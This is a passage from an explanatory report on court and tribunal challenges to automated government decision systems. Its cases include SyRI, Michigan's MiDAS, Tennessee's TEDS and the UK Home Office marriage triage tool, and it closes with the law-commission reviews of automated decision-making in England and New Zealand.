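| Successful reviews | 600 | 600 |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors corrected | 6% | 60% |

Agencies can have the same appeal figures even if they made different numbers of wrong decisions. Suppose outsiders see that two agencies each reviewed 1,000 decisions and that 600 of the challenges succeeded at each. At agency A, all 1,000 decisions were wrong, and the reviewers missed 400 of them. At agency B, the reviewers got every case right, so 600 of the decisions were wrong.

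Real programmes publish similar figures. Personal Independence Payment is Britain's main disability benefit for people of working age. Department for Work and Pensions statistics showed in 2020 that claimants had appealed about 9 percent of the decisions made after an assessment since 2013, and that tribunals had overturned about 5 percent of all such decisions. Around that time, claimants were winning roughly three-quarters of the cases that reached a hearing. The department could fairly say that 95 percent of its decisions had stood, but most of those had never been appealed.

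In the United States, private insurers run part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, and often require approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that these insurers refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed. This means that insurers reversed just under 10 percent of all refusals at least partly after an appeal.

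A decision can be reversed on appeal even if it was right on the evidence available at the time. A tribunal may be the first to hear a disabled person describe an ordinary day, or a doctor may send an insurer a missing test result. People also tend to appeal when they have a strong case or a good adviser, so the refusals that nobody appealed may well include a smaller share of mistakes than those that were appealed.

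Neither set of statistics identifies the cases in which software scored, sorted or recommended anything. The tribunal figures, even broken down by benefit and region, therefore cannot show whether automation has made British disability decisions better or worse. To find out, the agency would have to attach a code to each decision for the systems used on it, and the tribunal would have to record that code with the outcome.

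### SyRI and the model the court could not see

The Dutch government's SyRI (system risk indication) system linked records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to find people who might be committing fraud. Agencies and municipalities used it in projects aimed at particular neighbourhoods. Software compared each person's combined records with a risk model, and a match could lead to a risk report and an investigation of that person. The law did not require anyone to tell people that the system had processed their data.

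A coalition of civil society groups led by NJCM, a Dutch lawyers' human rights organisation, brought the case against the state in 2018, and two well-known writers and a trade union federation joined them. They challenged the legislation itself rather than a wrong decision on an individual's claim, so the case could go ahead even though few of the people flagged could have known about it. Organisations can challenge a whole programme this way only where the law lets them sue on behalf of the public.

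The state declined to disclose the model's indicators or their weights, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The state described the system as a fairly simple comparison of records, while the claimants described it as large-scale profiling. The District Court of The Hague found that it could not tell who was right, because the state had given it nothing it could check.

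On 5 February 2020, just under two years after the claim began, the court ruled that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But they found that the law had too few safeguards for such an intrusion, and that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked or whether it was biased against poorer neighbourhoods. They declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

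The judgment ended SyRI's legal basis but did not establish whether any risk report had been wrong. Nobody received compensation, and people whom the system had flagged learned nothing new about their own cases. In Britain, the Public Law Project (2021) nevertheless cited the judgment to the Law Commission as an authority on how the right to private life limits automated decisions.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

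In Michigan, by contrast, the agency told tens of thousands of people that they had committed fraud, so many of them knew something was wrong, but getting compensation took seven years.

MiDAS replaced the unemployment agency's older software in October 2013. When the earnings a worker reported differed from the employer's figures, the system sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. A worker who did not answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud, an order to repay the benefit and a penalty of four times the amount. The state then collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Some of the discrepancies came from spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, as in Nadia's case and Robodebt.

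Workers and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in 2015. That August the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone, and under a settlement in early 2017 it agreed to review past findings. *IEEE Spectrum* reported the results of the review in 2018. They are unusual because they separate automated decisions from others.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share found wrong |
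|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These are error rates, not appeal success rates, because the agency reviewed the findings whether or not the worker had complained. They are also the clearest figures available on the effect of human involvement. Officials seem to have removed many false accusations, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. An error rate of 44 percent is still very poor for a process that involved a person.

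The review led to refunds of about $21 million but did not compensate people for bankruptcies, lost homes or damaged credit. A separate class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages from the state. The agency argued that the workers had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, because the time limit for suing started when the state took someone's money, not when it sent the accusation. In July 2022 the court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages for a violation of the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October.

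Roughly 3,000 of the more than 40,000 people the agency had falsely accused qualified for a share of the settlement. Many of the others had already received refunds or had never paid.

### Tennessee and the categories the software skipped

TennCare is Tennessee's version of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and covers about 1.7 million residents. A person can qualify under any of dozens of categories, each with its own rules. In March 2019 the state started using software called TEDS to decide who was eligible.

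The categories matter most when someone's circumstances change. Suppose a woman who has been disabled since childhood receives a means-tested federal benefit that automatically entitles her to TennCare. When her father dies, she becomes entitled to a social security payment based on his earnings record, and the extra income disqualifies her from the means-tested benefit. A special category lets her keep TennCare, because the state must ignore that social security income. Software that applies only the ordinary income limit will end her coverage.

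Families who had lost coverage sued in 2020. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee allowed the case to proceed as a class action in August 2022 and held a five-day trial in November 2023. Its August 2024 ruling, *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), found that programming errors and design defects had kept TEDS from consistently considering every category, even when TennCare already had the necessary information.

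The evidence also showed that TennCare's notices misleadingly said it had considered all the grounds on which a person might qualify. The notices referred readers to a 95-page set of regulations for the legal basis, and did not mention a 90-day period in which people could supply missing information and have their eligibility reconsidered. TennCare also refused a hearing to anyone who did not raise what it called a "valid factual dispute". The woman in the example could hardly have raised one, because she would have had to know about an eligibility category that her letter implied TennCare had already checked.

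Because of that filter, a count of hearings is poor evidence. Before the trial, TennCare argued that it regularly sent appeals to hearings, citing 95 appeals against termination that had received a hearing and an order between 1 January and 27 June 2023. In an earlier opinion in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, the court called this evidence "tangential at best". That figure does not show how many people had lost coverage, how many had tried to appeal, or how many of the 95 appeals succeeded.

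The claimants succeeded at least partly on ten of the 15 issues, but they did not prove, for example, that TennCare had no system at all for accommodating disabled people. The court also found that TennCare had been slow to repair faults it knew about. It rejected any attempt to blame the software or the staff, finding that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers" (quoted in the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer*, 2024, by lawyers for the claimants).

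The claimants asked the court to declare the practices unlawful, restore coverage until TennCare had properly reassessed each person, and require notices telling people how to seek past benefits. They did not ask for damages. The judge ruled in their favor but told the parties to discuss remedies rather than granting the relief they sought. In September 2024, five and a half years after the software's launch, the parties were still in mediation and had not agreed on a remedy. An order that month from the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee confirmed that the ruling was not a final judgment.

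The ruling applies only to Tennessee, but other states may have the same fault. The Nashville radio station WPLN, citing an investigation by *Fortune* and KFF Health News, reported that about 25 states used similar systems designed by Deloitte and had similar problems. Lawyers in each state would have to bring a new case, though they would know from the Tennessee case where to look for faults.

### What claimants need to know, and when

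The UK Home Office uses a triage tool to decide which engaged couples to investigate for sham marriage, which means marrying to get round immigration rules. Lawyers at the Public Law Project suspected that the tool discriminated by nationality but could not inspect it, so they began asking for information in 2020.

According to the Public Law Project's account for the Legal Action Group, information about the tool came out in stages. An equality assessment showed that the tool used eight criteria, most of them blacked out. A reply that took nearly eight months revealed that the tool was a random forest, a machine learning model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that bias in its training data was a continuing concern. In early 2023, when the charity wrote to the Home Office as a step towards court, it learned that the tool now had six criteria. It does not know when or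 why the criteria changed, or whether any of the original eight are still used.

The Home Office also revealed that, since at least the end of 2021, staff had reviewed every case the tool marked red before deciding whether to investigate. The earlier documents had suggested that this did not always happen, so an argument that the Home Office investigated people without human review would already have been out of date by the time it reached a judge.

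Eight months is a long time in this kind of litigation, because a claimant in England and Wales must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months. Once a case is under way, the public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain its decision openly to the court. But claimants need the court's permission to proceed, which requires an arguable error, so their lawyers may have to identify the fault before they can rely on the duty of candour to reveal it.

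Claimants need different facts at different stages of a challenge. Once a claimant learns that software was involved, their lawyers need to know roughly what it did before they can plead a case, including which data it used and whether an official could depart from the result. They will probably need outcomes for different groups to prove discrimination, and they need the formula itself to prove that it misstates a statute. Public Law Project researchers are now studying these needs systematically, with funding from the Nuffield Foundation. They plan to analyse past judicial reviews, interview lawyers and hold focus groups with public officials, then compare what litigants needed with what they got from registers, information requests and the duty of candour. The project's page does not yet list any findings.

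They may find the same problems as the charity's earlier work. *AI and automation* (Leslie, 2024) concludes that existing ways of getting redress, including the courts, are not working as they should, largely because of a lack of transparency. The Public Law Project's staff are lawyers who bring these cases, so they have an interest in wider disclosure. Sinclair's finding that there have been very few British challenges in ten years is consistent with their account, but there could also be few challenges because most claimants settle early or win at a tribunal.

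Changes to a system during a case can complicate a challenge even when lawyers have good access. In Tennessee, the court used both present and past tense in its questions, asking whether the state "considers/considered" every category and "lacks/lacked" a system for disabled people, because a practice might have changed since the claim began. Fixing a system helps future claimants but doesn't show how the old version affected past ones. A claimant can ask a court to order an agency to preserve its old rules and code, but must do so before anyone overwrites the files.

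### Gaming, security and cost

The Public Law Project appealed for disclosure of the remaining criteria and lost. The Upper Tribunal's decision, *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), sets out the arguments. The Home Office feared that couples would change their behaviour to avoid meeting the criteria, and that organised crime groups, some of which coerce vulnerable people into marriage, would sell advice on how to pass. The first tribunal to hear the case agreed that such harm was likely and that the very strong public interest in enforcing the law outweighed the interest in disclosure. The Upper Tribunal found no legal error in this.

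The fear that couples would game disclosed criteria is more reasonable for some criteria than for others. The Home Office eventually disclosed two, the age difference between the couple and the number of flights they had taken together. A couple could buy some cheap flights but could not change their ages. The Home Office released the age criterion because age is a protected characteristic and it thought the public should be able to understand any indirect discrimination. It could have applied the same reasoning to nationality, since Local Government Lawyer reported that the Public Law Project's central complaint was that the tool failed some nationalities disproportionately often. But the first tribunal thought that seeing the criteria would do little to explain this pattern, because it might equally result from which couples registrars referred to the tool.

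That is partly right, and it suggests disclosing the tool's results by country instead. Suppose registrars refer 1,000 couples from one country and 1,000 from another, and the tool fails 300 of the first group and 100 of the second. Those figures would show a disparity in how often the tool fails each group without revealing its criteria. To tell whether the tool was wrong, someone would also need the results of the investigations.

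The Dutch and British states made the same argument about gaming but got opposite results, largely because the judges were deciding different questions. The Hague court had to decide whether a law contained enough safeguards, so secrecy counted against the state. The British tribunals had to decide whether to make a document public. They could read the criteria themselves, and the Upper Tribunal did so in a closed part of its hearing. Courts could also use closed sessions in challenges to the tools themselves, but claimants could not point out flaws in evidence they were not allowed to see. An independent expert who could test the system and keep its details confidential would reduce that problem.

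One ruling in favour of secrecy can also influence later ones. When somebody asked about the business rules of another immigration tool, IPIC, the Home Office pointed the Information Commissioner to the earlier decision on the marriage tool, according to an ICO decision notice. Earlier notices are not binding, but they can guide similar cases.

In another ICO case, the Department for Work and Pensions cited government guidance that also lists privacy and intellectual property among the risks of publication. Neither risk is a strong reason to withhold from claimants the formula that reduced their benefit.

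Cost also limits challenges. A British central department can refuse an information request if finding the material would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours' work. Searching several archives for old code, test results and change requests could easily take longer. Poor records make searches slower, so the limit gives the most protection to the agencies that have documented their systems worst. Remedies can be expensive too. The Tennessee court put off deciding whether the state could afford an injunction until it had ruled on whether TennCare had broken the law, so that the cost of a repair would not affect that ruling.

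### Two law commissions

The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, thinks the courts cannot resolve the legal problems with public sector automated decisions case by case. Its 2025 programme includes a project on these decisions because public law developed to hold human officials to account, and Britain has no specific legal framework for decisions made by or with software. Basic questions remain open, such as whether an agency may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory duty. The Law Commission also considers judicial review badly suited to scrutinising such decisions, and describes developing a coherent framework as arguably the most significant current challenge in public law.

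The Law Commission plans to begin by identifying important systems across government and the legal barriers they face, and then to work on general solutions and with particular departments. The project could end in an overarching law, separate reforms for individual departments or a guide to good practice. How much it helps claimants would depend on which of these it produces, because a statute could create new rights to information but a department could ignore a guide. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026, but gives no date for a consultation or report.

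The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants the government to move faster. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, it concluded that patchy laws and uncoordinated regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It also objected that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. A law limited to AI could still miss a simple calculation such as a division by twelve. The Law Commission's subject is wider and includes "algorithmic processes", so it might cover such a calculation.

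New Zealand's justice minister asked the country's Law Commission for a similar review in April 2026. *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the announcement, gives as much weight to helping agencies as to protecting the public. Without a clear framework, each agency deals with legal risks on its own, which can expose the government to liability and make officials needlessly cautious about useful systems.

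Under its broad definition of automated decisions, the New Zealand Law Commission will consider:

- whether an agency needs authority in legislation before it automates a decision, and what form that authority should take,
- how existing administrative, human rights, privacy and information law applies,
- which safeguards to add, and for which bodies and decisions,
- the effects on Māori, including who controls data about them.

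The commission may recommend exceptions, such as for public safety and national security. It will not rule on whether any particular system is lawful, so people with complaints about one will still have to use the existing routes. The commission intends to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The government will then decide whether to act on the recommendations.
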